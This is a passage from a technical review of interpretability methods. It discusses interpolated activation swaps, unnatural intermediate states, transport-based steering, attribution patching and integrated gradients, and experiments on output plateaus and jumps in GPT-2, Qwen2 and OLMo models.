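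Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence is weak. In the name task, the MLP direction reversed the model's preference for only 4.2% of prompts, although the model solves 91.6% of them. They often see interchange intervention accuracies around 85% in their own work, and they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. This objection is reasonable for the name experiment but applies less well to the facts experiment, where the learned directions did change the model's answers.

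Both groups would agree that the hidden state (3, 2, 1) produces the output 5. That is true of the function that the rest of the network computes, but it doesn't explain how the network copies a real input, because the second unit is zero for every real input. Wu and colleagues themselves write that explanations should concern variation within the set of states that real inputs can produce, which they call the data-induced submanifold. In the toy network this set is the line (x, 0, x), and the patch moves the hidden state off that line.

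A state can also lie off that line without making the conclusion wrong. Patching only the third unit from 5 into 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, since the first and third units are always equal. The experiment still correctly identifies the third unit, because the output doesn't depend on the first. So an unnatural state doesn't by itself invalidate a result, but the researcher has to find out whether the unnatural part contributed to it.

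### How common unnatural states are

Grant and colleagues measured this for three common interventions. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second replaces an activation in the same model with a reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned directions. The third swaps the part of an activation that lies in a subspace found by a version of distributed alignment search, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

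Grant and colleagues paired each altered activation with a natural one that it should resemble, and compared the two collections using the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one collection must move to turn it into the other. All three interventions gave larger distances than those between natural activations. The interventions were applied at full strength and had good behavioural results, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the activation was natural. None of the three was an interpolation, however, and Grant and colleagues point out that the distances don't show that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

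A divergence counts as harmless to a claim about a computation if the computation gives the same output without it. The simplest case is a change in the null space of the next matrix. Another is a change to the size of a coordinate when later layers use only its sign. If a swap replaces 6 with 2 in that coordinate, the output stays the same, even if 2 never occurs together with the other values in the state. Whether the divergence is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that cancels out by the end of the network can still alter activations in the layers in between.

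A pernicious divergence, in their terms, brings in computation that real inputs of the relevant kind don't use. Their example is a network with a four-number state (a, b, c, d) and three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with scores of 0. The third unit is zero in all four cases.

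The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A with a score of 0.5. The whole score comes from the third unit, which no real input activates, so the result doesn't show that the added vector contains what makes something an A.

The same change can affect the network's answer only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. After the intervention, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On natural states, no value below 1 would lead to C, but an experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this discrepancy.

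### Hidden pathways at α = 0.5

Interpolation is safer than adding an average difference in one respect. The third unit's input, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum of the state, so it changes linearly with α. This input is zero or negative at all four natural states, and therefore at every mixture of them. In general, if a ReLU unit takes an interpolated activation directly as input and outputs zero at both endpoints, it also outputs zero at every point between them.

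Mixing can still switch off units that should be active. The midpoint of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its score is zero. The network classifies both original states as A but not their midpoint, so the problem isn't specific to blending different concepts.

Normalisation can cause a mixed activation to turn on a unit that is silent for both of the originals. Suppose red is (1, 0), green is (0, 1), and a unit computes ReLU(r + g − 1.2), where r and g are the two coordinates. The input to the ReLU is −0.2 for red, for green and for their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), so the unit is silent for all three. But if a normalisation layer first stretches the midpoint to length 1, its coordinates become about 0.71 each and the input rises to about 0.21, which activates the unit.

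Even without normalisation, a unit in a second layer can respond to a mixture of two activations when it responds to neither one alone. Suppose one unit detects red with ReLU(r − 0.5), another detects green with ReLU(g − 0.5), and a later unit applies a ReLU to 0.25 minus their sum. For red (r = 1, g = 0) or green (r = 0, g = 1), one detector gives 0.5, so the later unit gives 0. At the midpoint, both detectors give 0, so the later unit gives 0.25 and could then affect the answer about the "half red, half green" apple. If real sentences with no colour in them also activate the later unit, the network may be treating the mixture as colourless. If no real sentence activates it, the answer depends on a hidden pathway.

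A midpoint that matches no real input can be harmless for one claim but not for another. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one coordinate, which is −3 for red and 5 for green. At the midpoint the coordinate is 1, so the network answers "green", even if no real apple sentence gives a value near 1. This doesn't undermine the claim that the coordinate controls the answer, but it would undermine the claim that the network represents a state between red and green, because the later layers ignore how large the coordinate is.

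### Training swaps to stay natural

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues change how distributed alignment search chooses its subspace. For each swap, they average the natural activations from inputs that have the variable values the swap should produce. They add a term to the training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, that favors swapped states close to this average in distance and direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term lowered the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

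Grant and colleagues also tried applying the term only to the subspaces for the variables, using artificial data with ten classes. Training on this term alone, instead of on the network's behaviour, reduced the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also worked better on classes they hadn't been fitted to. Across training runs, larger divergence went with lower accuracy on those new classes (R² = 0.73). This is some evidence that natural-looking swaps generalise better, though it comes from a small network with simple features. They acknowledge that the method reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence and can't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains.

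An average of natural activations is also a mixture, so it may not be a natural state. In their four-number example, the average of the two class A states is the same (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) state that the network fails to recognise as A. As another safeguard, they suggest projecting an altered state onto the convex hull of the class (the smallest convex set that contains its activations). Projecting (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) gives that midpoint again. The network then no longer answers A, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the earlier A answer. The third unit's activity supports that diagnosis, but the projected state is a poor control because the network treats it differently from every real A.

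A half-strength swap poses a further difficulty because the method needs inputs that have the intended value. A researcher could find such inputs for a sum of 7 or for yellow in the colour network, but not for a colour halfway between red and green when apples are only ever one or the other. Averaging the activations for red and green apples would only reproduce the mixture the researcher wanted to check.

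### Steering by transport

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, address the problem in steering by replacing the usual fixed vector with a transport map, a function that turns the distribution of activations for one kind of text into the distribution for another. To limit computation, they fit a separate map for each coordinate. They collect that coordinate's values on, say, toxic and non-toxic sentences, sort both lists, pair the values by rank and fit a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β.

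Suppose a coordinate is spread evenly from −2 to 2 on the first kind of text and from 9 to 11 on the second. Adding the average difference, 10, gives values from 8 to 12, some outside the second range. The fitted line, T(a) = 10 + 0.5a, gives values from 9 to 11. When the data are sparse, Rodríguez and colleagues can also leave values outside the range used for fitting unchanged. They do this when removing a concept, but not usually when adding one.

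The formula (1 − λ)a + λT(a), where the strength λ runs from 0 to 1, is an interpolated intervention with T(a) in place of the source activation. At λ = 0.5, the coordinate in the example ranges from 3.5 to 6.5, values that neither kind of text produces. If the second range had been 0 to 2, the half-strength values would have run from −1 to 2, all within the first range. So transport can give half-strength values that are individually realistic when the two distributions overlap. It also avoids the overshoot that a fixed vector causes at full strength.

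Mapping each coordinate separately to match its target distribution doesn't guarantee realistic combinations of values. Suppose one kind of text produces only the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other only (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate has the same distribution in both kinds, so the map T leaves every state unchanged, and even at λ = 1 the result is not a state of the second kind. Interpolation also follows a straight line from a to T(a), so if the two are equally long and perpendicular, the midpoint has about 0.71 of their length.

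In practice the method often works well. Rodríguez and colleagues report that it reduced toxic output by a factor of up to 7.5 in Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, with little loss in general ability. They also steered a model towards football as it continued the words "Once upon a time". At λ = 0 it wrote about an old man who lived in a forest and collected mushrooms. At λ = 0.5 it wrote about a woman who played soccer with her friends on Saturday mornings, and at λ = 1 about the history of watching football on television. The text at λ = 0.5 is fluent and moderately focused on football, so the later layers can produce sensible text from these mixed states. We would have to compare activations to learn whether those layers process the states as they would a real text that mentions football in passing.

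## The argument that networks respond linearly, tested with gradients

In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, an essay he labels "pretty speculative", Beren Millidge collects many good reasons to expect half a swap to have half the effect of a full one. He claims that networks store most concepts as directions in activation space, so a researcher who finds the right direction can strengthen a concept, remove it or interpolate along it. Some of his evidence comes from image models, including one trained on photographs of celebrities. Moving an internal vector along a straight line in that model adds sunglasses or longer hair, and the images along the way are still recognisable. Simple linear classifiers can also read many concepts from activations, and deleting a linear subspace can often remove a concept.

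Millidge suspects that training favours this arrangement, because gradient descent has trouble finding strongly nonlinear functions and because units such as ReLU are almost linear. In the comments he guesses that feature representations are about 90% linear, and calls the number completely uncalibrated.

The design of a transformer adds to the case. Suppose an experimenter puts a mixed activation h(α) into the residual stream at the final position. The vector that the model converts into logits is then

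h(α) + everything the later layers add,

and the first term moves in equal steps as α does. The conversion to logits is linear apart from a normalisation step, so only normalisation and the later layers can bend the response. Steering by degrees fits this picture too. At half strength, the football intervention of Rodríguez and colleagues produced a story that was moderately about football. There is also a quick way of estimating a swap's effect that assumes a linear response, and for many parts of a network its estimates come close to the measured effects.

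### How a network stores a concept and how it uses it

Millidge's essay is mainly about linear representation, the storage of a concept as a direction. When commenters asked what was linear, Millidge replied that he didn't mean the function from input to output, which is clearly nonlinear. He pictures a network as an encoder that turns the input into an internal vector and a decoder that turns this vector into the output, and either can be nonlinear. Adding or scaling internal vectors should then give outputs that correspond to sums or scalings of concepts. This predicts what a mixture means, but not how fast any logit changes between α = 0 and α = 1.

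If a network stores redness linearly, its later layers might respond to the stored value in proportion, like the function f from two sections ago, with a threshold, like g, or not at all. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a network with three inputs, i, j and k, and three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k and k. Only the second unit affects the output, so interpolating the first from 4 to 9 does not change the output, even though that unit encodes i + j perfectly.

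A linear classifier trained on activations, called a probe, can't show whether the network responds linearly either. A probe computes a score w · h + b. Its score on a mixture equals (1 − α) times the base's score plus α times the source's, whatever the later layers do. So when a probe scores the midpoint as half green, the result reflects only the probe's own linearity.

A network can respond linearly even when its representation is not linear. Fraser and Wielopolski's colour network arranges its hues around a circle, but its output still shifted roughly in proportion to the amount of red they removed.

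One commenter on the essay offers an argument that would link how networks store concepts to how they use them. Networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions must overlap slightly, and every active concept leaks a little into the others. A layer that responded nonlinearly to one concept would therefore give different results depending on which others were active. But this doesn't clearly favour f over g, because a leak of 0.1 changes the output of f by 0.1, while g stays at zero until 0.45 and so removes the leak.

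### Extending the slope at the base

The estimate that assumes a linear response is attribution patching. Let m(h) be the output measure, such as a logit difference, when the chosen activation is h and the rest of the run comes from the base input. Write F(α) for the value of m at the mixture h(α). The gradient ∇m(h) lists how fast m changes with each entry of h, and the chain rule gives the slope of the curve at any mixture:

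F′(α) = ∇m(h(α)) · (h_source − h_base).

Attribution patching takes the slope at α = 0 and extends it as a straight line to α = 1:

effect of the full swap ≈ ∇m(h_base) · (h_source − h_base).

If F is a straight line, its slope is the same everywhere and the estimate is exact, but an exact estimate doesn't prove that F is straight. The curve α + 4α²(1 − α) has a slope of 1 at the start and a value of 1 at the end, so attribution patching estimates it exactly. Yet the curve reaches 1 at α = 0.5 and rises above it before returning to 1 at the end.

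Researchers use the method because it is fast. A real swap needs a new run of the network for every component, whereas the gradient method estimates the effects for all components from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda calculates that the method is about 30,000 times faster for testing each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He presents it as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests.

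Nanda compared the estimates with real swaps in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. The estimates matched the swaps well for the outputs of attention heads, the quantities inside the heads, and the outputs of most layers, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. He thinks the first MLP works as an extension of the model's token embeddings, which have only about 50,000 possible values and so probably no smooth structure between them.

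The failure on the residual stream matters more for interpolation. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough step, and a single head's output is usually a small part of the stream. Estimates for single heads can therefore be accurate even if the response is strongly nonlinear between one whole activation and another.

### Three ways to bend the line

Nanda had expected the estimate to be nearly perfect for the residual stream close to the final layer, where little remains except the conversion to logits. He found that normalisation alone made it inaccurate. For example, suppose the base activation is (1, 0) and the source activation is (0, 1). The network divides the mixture by its length and outputs the second coordinate minus the first. The output rises from −1 to 1 as the mixture moves from base to source, so the full swap has an effect of 2.

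The difference between the activations is (−1, 1). Its first part, (−1, 0), points opposite to the base activation. A small step in that direction only shortens the vector, and normalisation restores the length, so this part adds nothing to the slope at α = 0. The other part, (0, 1), gives a slope of 1. Attribution patching therefore predicts half of the true effect. Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient, which in this example gives 2, the true effect. He considers this reasonable as long as the model doesn't use normalisation to compute anything important.

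A response can also be nonlinear when it depends on two features together. For example, how much an attention head attends to a position depends on the product of a query vector and that position's key vector. In the simplest case the output is xy. If the base has x = y = 0 and the source has x = y = 1, the response along the line is α². Its slope at the start is zero, so the gradient estimate is zero, although the full swap has an effect of 1. If the base already has y = 1 and the swap changes only x, the response is α and the estimate is exact. Whether the network responds linearly therefore depends on what the two inputs share, which is why Nanda recommends prompts that differ in one key feature.

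Nanda also describes attention heads that compensate when another head fails. Their effects roughly cancel over the full step from one activation to the other but are strongly nonlinear in between. These heads appear important under attribution patching but not under a full swap. A curve that starts with a steep slope and ends at its starting level must have moved away and returned, so a partial swap would show a response here that the full swap misses.

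### A measured bend, and a poor choice of measure

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to the connections between components to find circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, the estimates were weakly related to the effects of real swaps (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

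The slope is weak evidence for that. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary fitted line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. If the two sets of scores had equal spreads, scatter alone would give a slope of about 0.52. Syed and colleagues provide better evidence by measuring the effect directly. They took the connection with the most extreme estimate and interpolated its activation from one prompt's value to the other's. The effect rose quickly and then levelled off, so the starting slope overstated the full effect. They found the same pattern for the other outliers. These connections may not be typical, since they stood out for their large estimates.

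Despite the poor estimates, attribution patching recovered known circuits better overall than ACDC, an established method that uses real swaps. Finding a circuit only requires ranking the important connections near the top, so success at this task is weak evidence that responses are linear.

They also point out that the method fails completely with a common output measure, the KL divergence. This measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unmodified run. It is zero at α = 0 and can't be negative, so α = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is always zero.

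This also matters for interpolation. A plot of KL divergence against α starts flat even for a perfectly linear network, so a flat start is not evidence that the network ignores small changes. In the two-answer example, where the logit difference rises steadily from −1 to 1, the logit difference has covered 10% of its range at α = 0.1, but the KL divergence is less than 1% of its final value.

### Flat attention and cancelling paths

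In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues studied where attribution patching fails in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They were looking for false negatives, components that matter but receive a low estimate. One real swap is enough to check a false positive, but a false negative may go unnoticed because checking every component takes too much computation. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations.

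The most common cause was attention saturation. When only one key changes, the attention weight follows the same S-shaped curve that turns a logit difference into a probability. If the attention score rises from −6 to 6, the weight rises from 0.002 to 0.998, but the slope at the start predicts an increase of only 0.03, about 3% of the real one. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and using gradients only for the later computation. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two ordinary runs.

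A less common failure occurs when effects along different paths nearly cancel. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9, so the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. This can happen even when the response along each path is almost linear.

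To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through one layer at a time to zero, compute an estimate for each case, and average the sizes of the estimates. This needs an extra backward pass for every layer. They highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B that this method recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, so the paths through later layers must have offset most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this explanation can't apply to it in the same form.

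With these corrections, the method needed less computation to find the most important components than any other method tested. Plain attribution patching also beat the other alternatives, and it did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts. This is the best evidence that gradients at real activations carry useful information about full swaps. But these experiments cover only single neurons and the small vectors inside attention heads, and they test whether the estimates rank the most important components first. They don't show that moving a whole activation halfway to another has half the effect.

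### Averaging the slope over the whole line

If the slope changes along the way, one can measure it at every mixture and take the average. A curve's total rise is the integral of its slope, so

F(1) − F(0) = ∫₀¹ F′(α) dα = [average of ∇m(h(α)) over α from 0 to 1] · (h_source − h_base).

This method, integrated gradients, recovers the effect of the full swap exactly, however the curve bends, as long as the curve has no sudden jumps (corners, such as those from a ReLU, are fine). The method also divides the total effect among the entries of the activation, giving each entry its average gradient multiplied by its difference. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* interprets an entry's share as the average effect of increasing that entry slightly, measured along the line and scaled by how far the entry has to move.

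People usually apply integrated gradients between an input and a baseline of all zeros. *Causal Abstraction* replaces the baseline with the activation from a source input. The attributions then add up to the difference between the ordinary output and the output after the swap, so integrated gradients can compute the result of any interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues include this to connect the two methods. They don't recommend it in practice, because running the network once with the activation swapped gives the same number without an integral.

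The shares depend on the gradients at mixed states, which may not match any real input. Suppose r and g are coordinates for red and green, every real apple is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the network's output is r × g. The output is zero for every real apple, so the full swap has no effect. Along the path from red to green, the output is α(1 − α), which rises from zero to 0.25 and returns to zero. Integrated gradients gives red a share of −½ and green a share of +½. These correctly add up to zero, but both shares come from the combination of red and green, which occurs only in the mixtures.

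Even a correct share doesn't identify what an entry represents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives the example of a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, with one hidden unit for 3 + 4 and another for 5 + 2. With a zero baseline, both units receive a share of 7, although they represent different sums. An interchange intervention can distinguish them, since a source input that changes only the first two numbers will change only the first unit.

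### The threshold function again

Attribution patching fails completely on g, which rises from 0 to 1 between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55. Neither of g's two ReLU terms is active at α = 0, so the slope there is zero and the method predicts that the full swap will have no effect. Taking the gradient at the source instead gives the same prediction, because both terms are active at α = 1 and their slopes of 10 and −10 cancel. Averaging the gradient over the whole line gives the correct effect of 1, because the slope is 10 over a tenth of the line and zero elsewhere.

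In practice researchers average the slope at a handful of points, and the result depends on where the points fall.

| Where the slope is measured | Estimate for f | Estimate for g |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 only | 1 | 0 |
| α = 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| Five points: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five points: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten points: 0.1, 0.2, ... 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every point on the line | 1 | 1 |

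An average over five points can miss the jump or double it. The exact average slope is 1 for both functions because it equals the effect of the full swap. The shape of the curve is visible only in the separate slopes, before averaging.

The difference between the two methods still contains some information about shape. For a smooth curve it is

F(1) − F(0) − F′(0) = ∫₀¹ (1 − α) F″(α) dα,

where F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Bends near the base count the most, and an upward bend can cancel a downward one. In g, the slope rises by 10 at 0.45 and falls by 10 at 0.55, which contributes 10 × 0.55 − 10 × 0.45 = 1. A large difference therefore proves that the response is curved, but a small one doesn't prove that it is straight.

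### How the two methods compare in language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares plain and averaged attribution by the circuits they find. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, replaces the rest with their values on another input, and measures how closely the model's logit difference matches the original. It combines the results for circuits of many sizes into one score, where 0 is perfect and random rankings get about 0.7. The two averaged methods each use five steps. One mixes the two inputs at the bottom of the network, and the other mixes activations at each layer.

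| Task and model | Plain attribution | Averaged, mixed inputs | Averaged, mixed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Name completion, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Name completion, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Name completion, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Questions about an object's colour, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
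| Easier science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Averaging gradients along the line helps a great deal in Qwen-2.5, which suggests that in that model the slope at one end is a poor estimate of the slope elsewhere. Averaging makes no difference in GPT-2 Small or Llama-3.1 on the same task. On the science questions, averaging gradients over mixed activations makes the circuits much worse.

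The table does not measure curvature directly. Mueller and colleagues also ranked the connections by real swaps, which involve no approximation, and on the name task in Qwen-2.5 this ranking scored 0.49, far worse than plain attribution. They suggest this may be because they could only run it on fewer examples. They add that all these methods test connections separately, while building a circuit removes many together. A more accurate estimate for each connection can therefore give a worse circuit.

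*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison by correlating estimates with the effects of real swaps, using 100 pairs of prompts for the name task and eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 with the real effects, while those from the paper's own method, relevance patching, reached 0.956. Relevance patching improved the estimates less for attention outputs.

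Relevance patching also uses a single backward pass from the base, but it changes how the gradient is computed. It treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as Nanda suggested, and does the same with the attention weights. It also changes the slope of the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many language models use. The GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x, and relevance patching uses Φ(x) as the slope. This is the average slope of the GELU between 0 and x, so for a single unit the rule is equivalent to integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. At x = −0.75, for example, the GELU is at the bottom of a shallow dip and its true slope is almost zero, while the average slope is 0.23.

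This helps to explain why the method can match integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation. On a subject-verb agreement task in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. The contrast between 0.006 and 0.956 shows that the slope at a real activation can be almost useless even when a better linear rule predicts the full swap well. But both numbers are for the full swap, at α = 1, and a linear rule that predicts the effect there may still be wrong at α = 0.5.

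It also matters at which end the gradient is taken. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies relevance patching with the gradient taken on the corrupted prompt, because the experiment it approximates patches clean activations into the corrupted run. If the response were linear, the true slope would be the same at both ends and would equal the effect of the full swap. Checking this takes one extra backward pass and one real swap for each pair of inputs. The check would rule out a linear response in many cases without testing any mixtures, though a curve that bends in the middle could still pass. It would rule out linearity for g, whose slope is zero at both ends while the full swap has an effect of 1.

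### Training a network to respond linearly

Some researchers have tried to train networks to behave linearly between examples. *mixup* (2017), by Zhang, Cissé and colleagues, blends pairs of training inputs and blends their labels in the same proportions. A picture made of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". *Manifold Mixup* (2018), by Verma, Lamb and colleagues, does this inside the network. It mixes the activations of two examples at a randomly chosen layer, continues the computation from the mixture and trains the network to produce the mixed label. Each training step is therefore an interpolated intervention in which the mixed label specifies the correct output.

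Both papers report that networks classify new examples better after this training. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't already produce a linear response, since these methods would then have little to change. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from image classifiers.

The training target is also linear in probability, not in logits. Between two classes, the standard loss is lowest when the probability of the second class equals α, so the logit difference is ln(α/(1 − α)). This is 0 at α = 0.5, 1.1 at 0.75 and 2.2 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. If a network learned the target perfectly, its probability would follow a straight line and its logit difference a curve, whereas the earlier two-answer network had an S-shaped probability curve and a linear logit difference.

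Blended labels can also be wrong. In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (2018), Guo, Mao and Zhang use the term "manifold intrusion" for cases where a mixture's label conflicts with the labels of real examples. In the adding network, for example, the midpoint between the states for 4 and 10 is the state for 7, but its blended label would be "half 4, half 10". The probabilities of the two original answers should therefore change linearly only if the mixture doesn't already mean something else.

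## What happens to a language model's output along the line between two activations

Running a model at many values of α shows directly how its output changes with α. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did an early version of this experiment with GPT-2 Small. They gave the model ten-token pieces of web text, changed the residual stream at the last position after the first layer, and measured how far the output moved as the change grew. They either moved the activation along a straight line or rotated it through angles from 0° to 180° while keeping its length fixed.

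### Plateaus around real activations

The main comparison rotated activations in random directions, starting either from the activation of a real text or from a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. (The covariance records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together.) When the starting point was a real activation, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, whereas it began to change immediately when the starting point was a random vector. So real activations seem to sit on plateaus, regions where the output hardly changes. On the line between two perpendicular activations of equal length, a 40° rotation corresponds to α = 0.46.

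The random starting points are an essential control because Heimersheim and Mendel plotted KL divergence, which starts flat even in a perfectly linear network. There was no such plateau around the random vectors, so this property of KL divergence can't fully explain the plateau around real activations. They also report the effect in the distance between late-layer activations, which would grow steadily from the start if the response were linear.

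*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that more realistic artificial activations, built from the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, also lack the plateaus that surround real activations.

A second experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel comes closer to interpolation. They started from a real activation and moved either towards the activation of an unrelated text or in a random direction. The output jumped sooner on the way to the other real activation. Lee (2024) then found that the random baseline was flawed because the perturbation direction involved subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes a baseline that doesn't use the original activation. Heimersheim has since noted on the post that baseline effects may largely explain the difference. This weakens the claim that the model is especially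 sensitive to movement towards other real activations, but not the evidence for plateaus.

Interpolation moves the activation in the direction h_source − h_base, so each step from red towards green adds some green and removes some red. A jump in the output along the line could therefore come from losing the base's content or from gaining the source's, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

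### From one prompt to another

Janiak and colleagues ran the interpolation itself, on models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Call the two prompts p_A and p_B, and let A and B be their activations at the last position after the first layer. The experiment runs the model on p_A, replaces A with A + α(B − A), and repeats this for 50 evenly spaced values of α. If F is the residual stream at the last position after the final layer, just before the conversion to logits, the measure is the distance

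d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

Janiak and colleagues divide d(α) by d(1), so every curve runs from 0 to 1. In a network that responds linearly, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. The 50 values of α are about 0.02 apart, which is close enough to locate a jump to within about 2% of the distance between the two activations.

One pair of prompts consists of "The house at the end of the street was very", after which Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", after which it predicts "a". As α increases from 0, the output stays close to the output for the "very" prompt, then changes sharply over a short part of the line and barely changes after that. The output followed the same pattern for two other pairs. In one, the prompts end in "realized he was" and "realized he had". In the other, a woman picks up the phone to call "her" or "him".

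By contrast, the distance grew almost in proportion to α for "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". The same happened for "flipped through pages of" and "flipped through pages in", and for a hiker who admires a "breathtaking" or a "spectacular" view. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a stable region, where small changes to the activation leave the output nearly unchanged, while dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions.

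If they are right, whether a given model responds linearly depends on the pair of inputs. The same 0.5-billion-parameter model behaves roughly like f, the proportional response, between "mist" and "dust", and roughly like g, the threshold, between "very" and "in". Evidence for linearity from closely related inputs then doesn't carry over to distant ones. Researchers who swap activations usually want the answer to change, so they are more likely to be working with distant pairs. For those pairs, a quarter of a swap has almost no effect, and attribution patching gives little indication of the jump.

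The evidence for linear change is weaker than the evidence for the jump. The activations for "mist" and "dust" may be too close together for a bend to show, and dividing by d(1) hides how small the total change is. Also, d measures only how far the output has moved from its starting point, not in which direction. Suppose the output is a point in a plane, at (0, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. If the output at α = 0.5 is (0, 0.5), then d is 0.5, as it would be in a linear network, even though a linear network's output would be at (0.5, 0).

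The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs also comes from six hand-written examples in the smallest model. Janiak and colleagues saw a smaller difference in the larger Qwen2 models, and suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, nearly linear pairs would become rarer as models improve.

### A thousand pairs of book passages

To test more than hand-written examples, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve again rose slowly, then steeply, then slowly.

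The two house prompts are identical up to their last word, so at α = 1 the model is in exactly the state that the second prompt would produce. These pairs are unrelated passages, so α = 1 combines the activation at the last position of one passage with the earlier positions of the other. Even the full swap is therefore unnatural, and the right-hand end of the curve isn't the output for either passage.

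The median curve also doesn't show where individual pairs jump. If every pair jumped instantly but at a different α, the median would still jump from 0 to 1 once half the pairs had jumped. Janiak and colleagues avoid this problem by also finding the steepest slope of each pair's curve. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and those above 10 had different last tokens.

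They take this as evidence that stable regions are linked to meaning. But the passages in one of the pairs with a gentle curve, "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", both end in "the" and otherwise have little in common. The intervention comes after only one layer, so the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there. A simpler explanation is that the curve is gentle when the two final tokens are the same, whatever the passages are about, because A and B then start out close together.

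Some of the bend could also come from geometry. Suppose A and B are perpendicular and equally long, and normalisation removes the mixture's length, so the later layers respond in proportion to the angle it has turned through. That angle changes faster in the middle of the line than at the ends, as the hue does in the colour network, and the steepest slope is about 1.3.

| Curve | Steepest slope |
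|---|---|
| Response in proportion to α (f) | 1 |
| Gentlest pairs of passages | below 1.2 |
| Response in proportion to angle, perpendicular activations | 1.3 |
| Threshold function (g) | 10 |
| Sharpest pairs of passages | above 10 |

Geometry alone could produce a slope of 10 only if the two activations were more than 172° apart, pointing in almost opposite directions. It can therefore explain a mild S-shape, but hardly the sharpest curves. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around real activations when they held the length constant and rotated in equal steps of angle, which supports this conclusion.

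### Training, size and layer

In models with random weights, the curves for the book passages are close to straight lines. These models have normalisation, attention and MLPs, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jump. The curves become sharper during training, and this sharpening levels off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

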